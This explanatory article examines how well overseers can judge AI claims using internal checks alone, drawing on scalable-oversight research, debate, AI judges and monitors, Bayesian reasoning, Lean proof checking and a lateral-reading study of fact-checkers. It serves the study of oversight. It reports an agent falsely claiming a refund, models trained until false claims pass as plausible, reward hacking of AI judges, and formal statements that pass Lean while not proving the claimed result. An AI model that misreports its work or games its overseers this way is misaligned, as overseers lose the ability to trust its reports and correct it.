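# Can overseers verify AI claims without consulting outside sources, and what is lost?

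## The two ways of checking a claim, and how their results are measured

When an AI system answers a question, writes a report or issues a refund, an *overseer*, who may be a person or another AI system, has to decide whether to accept what it claims. The overseer can read the claim closely and compare it with what they already know, or they can check it against something outside the text. Checking outside the text takes time and money and is sometimes impossible, so it matters how much an overseer loses by not doing it.

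### Internal and external checks

Suppose an AI system gives this invented answer to a question about a town library:

> The Harlow Street library opened in 1962 and has not closed for a single week since. Last year it lent 48,000 books, 31,000 to adults and 19,000 to children, while its two librarians answered about 9,000 enquiries a day. Lending dipped in 1994, when the building shut for five months of repairs. A 2019 survey by Pettersen and Lowe in the *Journal of Civic Libraries* ranked it first in the county.

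An overseer with only these four sentences can still find three faults. The library's five-month closure in 1994 contradicts the claim that it never closed for more than a week. The loans to adults and children add up to 50,000, not 48,000. Two librarians working eight hours each would have just over six seconds for each of the 9,000 enquiries. But the overseer may be unable to correct a fault after finding it. With the loans, for example, the overseer cannot tell which of the three figures is wrong.

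Suppose the library opened in 1926, not 1962, and no *Journal of Civic Libraries* exists. The overseer couldn't detect either error from the text alone, because plenty of libraries opened in 1962 and the citation has the form of a genuine one. To catch these errors, the overseer needs the town's records and a catalogue of journals. If the AI system fixed the sum, the enquiries and the closure, the answer would read better, but its date and citation would still be wrong.

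An *internal check* uses only the claim, the argument offered for it and what the overseer already knows. An *external check* compares the claim with something the claimant did not write, such as a document, web search results, a database or a test run. Professional fact-checkers favour an external check called lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar page early to see what other sources say about it. *Source material* is the document, data or state of affairs that a claim is about and must agree with.

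The gap also appears in real answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI assistant that retrieved three passages for a user who wanted the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages did not settle the cost. Kumar and colleagues showed a language model only this reply and asked three times whether it contained an error, and the model found none each time. When the same model could also see the passages, it flagged the reply at once, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Without the passages, the faulty reply had looked like the caution an overseer would normally want.

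The overseer's own knowledge is a borderline case, but it counts as internal because using it requires no lookup. A reader who grew up near Harlow Street and remembers "1926" over the door will catch the wrong date, so what an internal check can catch depends on who is doing it. *Model memory*, the factual knowledge that an AI model holds from training, counts as internal for the same reason. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that rely on model memory alone. A model must score a claim such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" with no *retrieval*, meaning without fetching documents or search results. Model memory can cover famous landmarks well, but as Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, it is limited on recent events, rare names and specialised fields,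 and a model can be confidently wrong even about things it has learned.

A document that the claimant hands over is harder to classify. If the AI system attaches what looks like the library's annual report, it may have written the report itself. The document counts as external only if the overseer can confirm where it came from, for instance by fetching the same report from the town's website. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) included such a check in their experiments for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could not read the story under discussion, but the software highlighted every quotation that matched it word for word. Judges could therefore trust that a highlighted quotation was genuine, but it could still mislead them because the person quoting chose which words to show.

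### Who does the checking

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising an AI system that is more capable than its overseer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) set a strict requirement in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The method must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the system's reasoning, and it must use far fewer resources than the system it supervises. Much of the interest in these methods comes from training, where developers reward a model for answers that a judge approves, so the judge's mistakes affect what the model learns. Researchers test the methods by "sandwiching", in which people who know less than a model use it to try to match experts who know more than the model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people tried two hard question-answering tasks by simply questioning a model in conversation.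 This worked imperfectly, but better than the researchers had expected.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a game in which both systems see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may know nothing about passports, but can rely on the fact that an opponent who wants to win would have attacked a false statement. The proposal therefore depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also requires that the evidence debaters reveal is not itself a lie, which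 matters a great deal for an overseer without sources. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the judge never sees the coin.

In *consultancy*, the comparison case for debate, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a deliberate worst case, with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy rather easy for debate to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also ran a version in which the consultant chose its own side, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise drops the requirement to argue for wrong answers. Most everyday use of chatbots is also a form of consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*,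 observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and asking it follow-up questions, is already in a consultancy.

An *AI judge* is a language model that decides whether another model's output is correct or acceptable. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal of using one. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, while a model can apply the same instructions to any number of outputs. AI judges now rank models and supply rewards for training. In the basic arrangement, the judge sees only the output and whatever context the developer included with it. This material may leave out the state of some system, such as whether a program ran or what a database contains, or a fact missing from the model's memory, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. The survey also covers newer judges that fetch such evidence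 before they decide, which turns an internal check into an external one.

A *monitor* is a system or person that watches an AI agent's work and flags problems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, leading AI companies have separate AI models review transcripts of what agents did, and human reviewers then look at whatever the models flagged. Monitors need to catch agents that report success when nothing happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. The agent's message is polite and specific, and a monitor can show that it is false only by checking the database.

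### Why an overseer may have no sources

Cost is perhaps the most common reason to check claims without outside sources. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic charged developers $10 per 1,000 searches for its search tool (Willison, 2025). According to the tool's documentation, *Web search tool*, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. At those rates, an answer with thirty separate facts costs 30 to 90 cents to check. That is negligible for a law firm, but a developer checking a million such answers during training would pay at least $300,000, plus the cost of reading the results. Searching also takes time. Vazhentsev and colleagues put the delay from retrieval at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, which is a long time for a monitor that has to stop an action before it happens.

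Other overseers may not be allowed to search at all. A query about a patient or an unannounced merger can reveal confidential information to the search provider, and Anthropic's arrangements for zero data retention and for US health-privacy rules do not cover the version of its search tool that filters results. Administrators can switch search off for a whole organisation or restrict it to approved sites. Some overseers work on machines that are deliberately kept offline. Even when overseers can search, there may not yet be a reliable page about that morning's events.

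Checking a claim against an outside source can make an overseer's verdict worse if somebody has tampered with the source. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, planted fabricated pages among real search results and asked AI models for recommendations. Some models almost never endorsed the planted product, while others did so often. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, covers other attacks, which poison the collection a fact-checking system searches or push a false document up its rankings.

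### What an overseer can lose, and how to count it

Without external checks, an overseer may miss errors they would otherwise have caught, wrongly reject true claims, and reach a verdict on a smaller share of claims (lower coverage). They may also have less well-founded confidence in their verdicts, and the claimant may have less incentive to be accurate. The first three losses can be measured by simple counting. Suppose an overseer checks 100 claims from the text alone, and 20 of them are false.

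| | Rejected | Accepted | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 6 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| True claims | 7 | 63 | 10 | 80 |
| All claims | 13 | 72 | 15 | 100 |

The 9 false claims that the overseer accepted are *misses*, and the 7 true claims that the overseer rejected are *false alarms*. Coverage is 85%. Among the claims that received a verdict, the overseer caught 6 of 15 false ones, or 40%, and passed 63 of 70 true ones, or 90%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of those two shares:

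(0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. Plain accuracy would have hidden the weakness. The overseer was right on 69 of 85 claims, or 81%, but someone who accepted all 85 without reading them would have been right on 70, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The table also shows why false alarms deserve as much attention as misses. Only one true claim in ten was rejected, but true claims were so much more common than false ones that they made up 7 of the 13 rejections. More checking may not fix this. Zhang and colleagues point out that each additional check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If an overseer wrongly fails a true claim 5% of the time on each check, and rejects a claim at the first failure, then only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of true claims survive ten independent checks.

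*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats neither coverage nor accuracy as sufficient by itself. An overseer can appear very accurate by ruling only on easy claims. To address this, Badshah and colleagues set a maximum error rate for the verdicts given, then try to give as many verdicts as that rate allows. Their AI judge answers from model memory when it is confident, searches the web when it is not, and abstains if it is still unsure. In the table, 16 of 85 verdicts were wrong, an error rate of 19%. An overseer with a 10% limit would have to abstain more often or find better evidence.

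Many AI judges and monitors give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often grade these scores by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. No AI judge exceeded 0.65 in Advani's customer-service tests. The 20 false and 80 true claims above make 1,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.65 would mean ranking about 1,040 pairs correctly and 560 the wrong way round. AUROC does not depend on the threshold an overseer sets for treating a claim as suspicious, so it can't be used to predict how many false alarms a given threshold will produce.

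Confidence is harder to measure. Two overseers may both accept a correct opening date for the library, one because it sounded right and the other because she looked it up, and they would get the same score in the table. Badshah and colleagues call the failures of an AI judge working from memory "silent", because nothing in the verdict shows that it is unreliable. Asking for probabilities is one way to expose this. Michael and colleagues scored their human judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who was 60% sure of the wrong answer lost 1.3 points, and one who was 99% sure of it lost 6.6.

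A test on a fixed set of claims will miss how internal checking weakens an AI system's incentive to be accurate, because that loss affects claims nobody has made yet. A system rewarded for passing internal checks has reason to get its sums right but none to get the library's opening date right. Michael and colleagues warn that training on human ratings will teach models only to sound truthful if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. The same problem can arise with AI raters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a weaker AI model to judge a stronger one during training, found that debate helped, but the researchers still expect models trained this way to eventually exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

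## What theory says an internal check can and cannot settle

The sentence "The Harlow Street library opened in 1962" reads the same whether the library opened in 1962 or in 1926. An overseer who has only the sentence, however clever or patient, must therefore give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

This indistinguishability argument does not apply to claims that can be checked from the text alone, such as a sum. It also allows that an overseer who knows about the subject, or about how false claims tend to look, could catch some of them.

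### One text and two possible worlds

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, work out how many errors the argument forces on an overseer. Suppose an AI agent proposes a new rule for who may use which parts of a computer system, and the rule passes every test. In one world it stays safe after deployment. In another, different people start using a sensitive part of the system and some of them come to harm. The test record is the same in both worlds, so the overseer must approve with the same probability *p* in both, refuse with the same probability *q* and abstain with the same probability *r*. They are wrong with probability *p* in the harmful world and *q* in the safe one. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger of the two error rates is at least

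(1 − *r*) / 2

An overseer who always decides is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. Abstaining 20% of the time only lowers that minimum to 40%.

Behera and Payal also simulated 272 pairs of worlds like this. Nine decision rules that used only the test record necessarily gave the same decision for both worlds in every pair. The researchers then gave a monitor fresh reports of who had been harmed after deployment. With 20,000 attempted observations, it reached the right decision in all 272 safe worlds and all 272 harmful ones. In further tests, it stayed undecided for longer when the affected group was small or many outcomes were missing. The researchers designed the worlds to be indistinguishable, so the results do not show how often real overseers face such pairs.

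AI judges often compare two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, but the same problem remains. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI models that list what is in an image, proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same outputs but differ in which of two reports is more accurate, nobody can certify the better report from the outputs alone.

A more secure record does not help either, unless it contains the missing fact. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes two AI agents at one company. The first is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the second is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A tamper-evident log can show that the first agent read the documents and the second sent a message, but it would look the same whether or not anything from the documents ended up in the message. An overseer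 could settle the question if the log also recorded where the contents of each message came from and which were confidential, though Janssen notes that such a record could still be incomplete or false.

An overseer also cannot get the missing fact by thinking harder about the text. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. If the words of a claim are equally likely in both worlds, so is any summary of them, any chain of reasoning about them and any second opinion from a judge who has read only them. Kumar and colleagues use the theorem to explain why their AI judge could not spot the faulty reply about building costs without the retrieved passages. Thinking harder does help when the fault is in the text. For example, an overseer who reads quickly can miss that the library's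 loans to adults and children don't add up to 48,000.

### What background knowledge adds

An overseer's own knowledge is a second source of information, so the argument applies only to worlds that match both the text and everything the overseer knows. Partial knowledge can be enough. A resident who borrowed books at Harlow Street in 1950 can reject the 1962 date without knowing the right one. Under Kumar and colleagues' formal condition, a judge needs to distinguish two worlds only when they call for different verdicts. Knowing the general subject is not always enough to do this. A builder who knows what a second floor costs still could not tell whether the three passages gave a price.

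An overseer may need examples labelled as false to learn to detect false claims. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies an idealised detector that is given an endless list of correct statements and must eventually determine whether a language model ever produces anything that does not belong on the list. The paper proves that this is as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples of its correct sentences, which is impossible for many collections of languages. If the list also includes false statements, labelled as false, detection is always possible eventually. Somebody has to supply those labels, so an overseer who is good at spotting errors from the text alone may be relying on external checks that someone made earlier.

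### How much a plausible claim should raise confidence

Many false claims look worse than true ones, and an overseer can use this. Suppose 80% of an AI system's claims are true, and the overseer finds 95% of the true claims plausible but only 50% of the false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a plausible claim is true is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.76 / 0.86 ≈ 88%

Now suppose the developers train the system to satisfy its overseers until 95% of its false claims look plausible, the same share as its true ones. The chance that a plausible claim is true is then 0.76 / 0.95, or 80%, the same as before the overseer checked. Finally, suppose the overseer ignores how a claim sounds and consults an outside source that supports 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The results for 1,000 claims are as follows.

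| Test the claim has to pass | True claims that pass (of 800) | False claims that pass (of 200) | Chance that a claim that passes is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks plausible, ordinary errors | 760 | 100 | 88% |
| Looks plausible, optimised errors | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| A source supports it | 720 | 20 | 97% |

Checking the source rejects more true claims than the plausibility test does, 80 instead of 40, but accepts far fewer false ones. The value of each test depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the rate at which true claims pass divided by the rate at which false ones do. This is 1.9 in the first row, 1 in the second and 9 in the third. A test with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however strict it seems. If somebody plants pages so that the source supports 90% of false claims as well, its ratio falls to 1.

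An overseer who doesn't know that training has changed the errors will still give plausible-looking claims an 88% chance of being true and implausible-looking ones a 29% chance. Those figures were right before the training, but afterwards a claim has an 80% chance of being true whether or not it looks plausible.

A source matters even more when true claims are rare, as they may be on hard questions. If only 20% of claims are true and claims are optimised to sound plausible, the overseer can give a plausible claim only a 20% chance of being true. Support from the same source raises that chance to 69%.

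### When agreement counts as evidence

Without a source, an overseer can still ask for a second opinion or check how well the parts of a report fit together. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much such checks are worth. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even though each report may be weak evidence by itself, because they would be unlikely to agree unless the story were true.

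Agreement on an exact figure is better evidence than agreement on a yes or no, because independent sources rarely make the same error by chance when many answers are possible. Suppose one of ten suspects committed a theft, and each witness names the thief 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One witness raises the chance that the named suspect is guilty from 10% to 20%. If five witnesses independently name the same person, the chance rises to about 86%. With 100 suspects, two such witnesses are enough to reach about 86%.

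The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent and that each is at least slightly better than a random guess. If four of them copy the first, the chance stays at 20%. If they name the thief only 10% of the time, the chance stays at 10% however many of them agree. Laurence BonJour disputed the second assumption in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), arguing that agreement among independent reports could make them credible even if none was credible by itself. Erik Olsson rejected this in *Against Coherence* (2005). The calculation supports Olsson, because multiplying any number of likelihood ratios of 1 still gives 1.

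Olsson also proved that, even with independent and somewhat credible witnesses, no general measure of how well a set of statements fits together can guarantee that a better fit means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had reached a similar result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), although they argued that some sets of statements can still be ranked against each other. An overseer should be careful about treating a better fit as a sign of truth. For example, "The library closed for five months in 1994 because the roof was leaking" may seem to hang together better than "The library closed for five months in 1994", but it cannot be more probable, because the shorter statement is true whenever the longer one is.

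The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a precise test of whether a second opinion adds anything. The overseer should compare

P(second agrees | first asserts the claim, and it is true)

with

P(second agrees | first asserts the claim, and it is false)

A second opinion that agrees with the first is extra evidence only if agreement is more likely when the first opinion is right than when it is wrong. A guru's devoted followers fail this test because they repeat the guru's mistakes as faithfully as everything else. They would fail it even if they agreed with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate was the same whether the guru was right or wrong.

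Several answers from one AI model pass Goldman's test for some errors and fail it for others. Suppose a model repeats a correct answer 95% of the time. If it makes a random slip in a long calculation, it might repeat the same wrong result only 5% of the time, so a matching second answer is strong evidence that the first had no such slip. But if the model learned the wrong opening date in training, it may repeat that date 95% of the time too, and asking again adds no evidence. Kumar and colleagues' judge approved the faulty reply about building costs in all three of its runs. Omissions are no easier to catch by asking again. *From Seeing to Reporting* includes the case where every report on an image leaves out the same object, so the reports are identical to those the model would have given if the object were absent.

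Checking a claim with a second model helps to the extent that the two models make different errors. Goldman warns that experts who have never influenced each other may still not be independent, since people in one field often learn from the same third parties. AI models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. An overseer has more reason to count the second model's opinion if that model reached it in a different way, such as by redoing a calculation from the raw figures. Goldman would also count the opinion of a second expert who relied on the first expert's argument, provided that the second expert looked for flaws in it and would have disagreed if they had found one.

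### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none they would rely on. An overseer judging a more capable AI system is in a similar position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the experts' abilities, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

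An overseer without outside sources has full access only to the arguments. Goldman describes two ways to use them. In *direct* justification, the novice checks the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. This is difficult because many premises are "esoteric", meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. In *indirect* justification, the novice judges how the experts perform. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice may infer that the first knows more and so is more likely to be right. Debate between AI systems often relies on this inference, although the mathematical results supporting debate assume a judge who can check some last step directly. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. This warning matters more with language models,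 because they write fluently about almost anything.

Agreement and appraisals both come from other people. An overseer can use them without looking anything up only if the overseer already knows about them, for example from remembering how a model did in an independent evaluation. If an AI system mentions a consensus or a credential in its answer, that is another claim for the overseer to check.

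Evidence about interests is easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader who knows who paid for a study can discount it without understanding any oncology. An overseer may know that a developer rewarded an AI system for approval rather than accuracy. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't help the overseer choose between two debaters with the same incentive or identify which of one system's claims are false.

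Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001, almost nobody could have worked out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning astronomy. An overseer can likewise record an AI system's claims and check them once the answers are known. The overseer then needs no outside source when judging a new claim, but did need one to check the earlier claims. The record is a weaker guide if the developer has since replaced the model, or if the new claims are of a kind that nobody ever gets to check. In the second case, the system could have a perfect record on checkable claims and still be unreliable on the rest.

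One reply to Goldman is that using these criteria well takes expertise the novice lacks. A novice may not recognise that a rebuttal misses the point, or that a credential has little to do with the question. This is a serious objection to judging experts by their arguments, but a weaker one to judging them by their track records, at least where anybody can see the outcome. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, challenges the assumption that expert judgments deserve extra trust, citing evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, working out who knows more may not reveal who is right. But Mizrahi's objection has less force against an expert whose past answers the novice has seen proved correct. Goldman's conclusion is "decidedly mixed", partly because novices can rarely get track records; a juror, for example, cannot leave the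 courtroom to look one up.

### Claims that carry their own proof

The indistinguishability argument does not apply to claims whose truth or falsity doesn't depend on what the world is like. For example, a library cannot have closed for five months but never for more than a week, so an overseer can reject that claim without consulting any records. Overseers can check calculations in the same way. If a report says that lending rose by 20%, from 40,000 books to 48,000, an overseer can confirm the percentage without records, but still cannot tell whether the library lent 48,000 books.

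Mathematical proofs extend this to claims that the overseer could never have worked out alone. A proof may be very hard to find, but once it is written in full detail, checking it is mechanical. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but it takes so many steps that they use software such as Lean. Running Lean is an external check because it is a kind of test run, but it needs no facts about the world beyond the text of the proof. The overseer has to trust Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that accepts or rejects each proof, but not the AI system that wrote the proof. According to Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, users can also export proofs and check them independently,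 which is a useful precaution because developers have already had to fix one bug that affected the kernel's soundness.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The next day it withdrew three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A reader can find a sign error using only the manuscript, so an internal check was possible but was not carried out. Lean checks every step and would have rejected a proof that depended on the faulty one.

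Lean checks a proof against a formal statement written in code, but someone must still confirm that this statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

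A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous, because it can make a statement too easy to prove. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes a theorem named "primes_are_odd", which states that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the statement is true but empty, and Lean accepts the proof. An overseer who reads only the theorem's name and Lean's verdict would think the AI system had proved that all primes are odd, which is false because 2 is prime.

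Sometimes the code proves a real result, but a smaller one than the paper's. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. An overseer who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever there was code would be wrong in roughly one case in eight.

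Comparing a formal statement with the claim it is meant to express can take a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that they were right. This is reasonable, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But this is evidence from coherence, and a faulty statement can still have a valid proof, as the theorem about primes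 equal to 4 shows.

An overseer can avoid some of this work by writing the formal statement before the AI system starts, or by taking one from a library that experts have reviewed. Software can then confirm that the system proved exactly that statement and added no assumptions.

The overseer also has to run the check, or know that somebody trustworthy has run it. An AI system could write "the proof is checked in Lean" whether or not anyone had checked it. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

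## How fact-checkers, historians and students judged unfamiliar websites

Few claims come with a proof that software can check, so an overseer with a few minutes to spare can usually either read the text closely or find out what other people say about it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched how 45 people made this choice when judging unfamiliar websites, with everyone free to search the internet. The professional fact-checkers searched almost at once, while most of the historians and students tried to judge the websites by looking at them.

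### How the study worked

The participants were ten fact-checkers from well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, ten historians who taught at four-year colleges, and 25 first-year students at Stanford University. The researchers expected all three groups to do well. Historians judge sources for a living, and Stanford rejected 95% of its applicants in 2016.

Each participant worked on a laptop with live websites and thought aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. They repeatedly told participants to do whatever they would normally do, including opening new tabs or leaving the site. The researchers allowed five minutes for most tasks, because people rarely spend longer than that on a web page, and gave a one-minute warning.

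The researchers wrote a scoring guide for each task. Two coders, one of them McGrew, tested the guides on about a quarter of the data and agreed 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90. So the coders applied the guides consistently, but they could have done that even if the guides rewarded the wrong things.

The paper reports three of the six tasks participants completed: comparing articles on bullying from two organisations of paediatricians, judging a website about the minimum wage, and finding out who had paid for a lawsuit. The results also appeared in the journal *Teachers College Record*, as McGrew and Wineburg's *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019).

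| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the breakaway paediatricians' site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Score on the main paediatricians' site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the breakaway group's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s (nine never left) |
| Score on the minimum wage site (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the firm behind the minimum wage site | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
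| Score on who paid for the lawsuit (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

### Two organisations of paediatricians

The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College's article, "Bullying at School: Never Acceptable", advised schools not to treat any group of students as at special risk. Wineburg and McGrew object that several studies have found LGBT students more likely to be bullied than others.

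Participants got two points for an accurate and specific description of an organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one. Calling the two organisations equally trustworthy counted as wrong. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the sites, and 60% of the students preferred the College's.

One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing its name into Google. Wineburg and McGrew call this first step *taking bearings*, which means finding out where a text comes from before reading it closely. The fact-checker read about the split on Wikipedia and returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. This time he noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out". He said it was often code for students of colour or gay students, and that he would never have known this from the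 article alone.

Most of the students who left the College's first page did not do this. They clicked on whatever interested them, often elsewhere on the same site. By the end, only three of the 25 could tell the two organisations' positions apart, and two of those three had found the information by accident.

A careful reader could have learned a good deal about the College without leaving its site. Its mission statement described a married father and mother as the best setting for a child, and its position statements openly opposed abortion. One historian noticed a link to Focus on the Family on the resources page, knew that the evangelist James Dobson had founded that organisation, and correctly guessed the College's view of homosexuality. On this site, a reader with the right background knowledge could judge the College almost as well without a search.

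### What misled the readers

Most of the historians and students relied on features that anyone can add to a website. They mentioned the College's official-sounding name, its logo, its .org address, the article's abstract and the author's "M.D." One student liked the bullet points, the section headings and the lack of advertisements. Another thought ".org" might mean a government agency had subsidised the site.

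References were especially persuasive. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the list at the end of the College's article. One said that these were "all academic journals", but only six of the ten references were to journal articles. The other four were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and the Alliance Defense Fund, a legal advocacy group. The historian could have seen this by reading to the end of the list, so the mistake came partly from not checking the article itself. None of the comments quoted in the paper are about whether the cited studies supported the College's advice, which a reader could have learned only by opening the studies.

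Wineburg later suggested that historians trust references because of how their own field works. In a passage quoted in MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, he explains that scholarly publishing has several safeguards against bad citations, while an unfamiliar website has none. A reference list in a journal is good evidence of reliability because editors and reviewers are likely to catch a careless or dishonest author's bad citations. On a website, an unreliable author can add a reference list as easily as a reliable author can, so the list barely helps readers tell them apart (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

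Many libraries teach students to look for these same features. One popular checklist, the CRAAP test, covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Wineburg and McGrew argue that such checklists may make students easier to fool, because they direct students' attention to the features a website's owner can most easily fake.

### A website with a hidden owner

In the second task, participants judged an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food prices would rise and jobs would disappear. The site's "About" page said it was a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. But Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, had created both the site and the institute, and neither website mentioned the firm. Participants could have found the College's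 views on its site, but however closely they read minimumwage.com, they could not have learned who ran it.

One fact-checker, whom the paper calls Checker A, worked as follows:

1. She glanced at the article for six seconds and clicked on "About", where she found the name of the Institute.
2. She opened the Institute's website in a new tab, looked at its description of itself and said, "This is profoundly not helpful."
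3. A little over half a minute into the task, she searched for the Institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a website that tracks lobbying and public relations, which listed the Institute as one of several front groups for a PR firm.
4. SourceWatch quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the Institute's address and seen no sign that it had an office there. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched within it for the Institute's name.
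5. After just over two minutes, she concluded that the Institute was not a legitimate organisation. Only then did she go back to minimumwage.com.

She had barely read the article. Her two sources were also not fully independent, because SourceWatch had taken the quotation from the radio story. She checked that story and confirmed that the reporter had said this, but she was still relying on one reporter's visit.

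Historian K also decided to look the site up, about a minute into the task. She was right to leave the site, but she typed "minimum wage.com" into the search bar, with a space after "minimum" and no quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?" and got nothing useful. She then gave up searching, returned to minimumwage.com and clicked on its "Research" tab to see whether she could judge the quality of the research herself.

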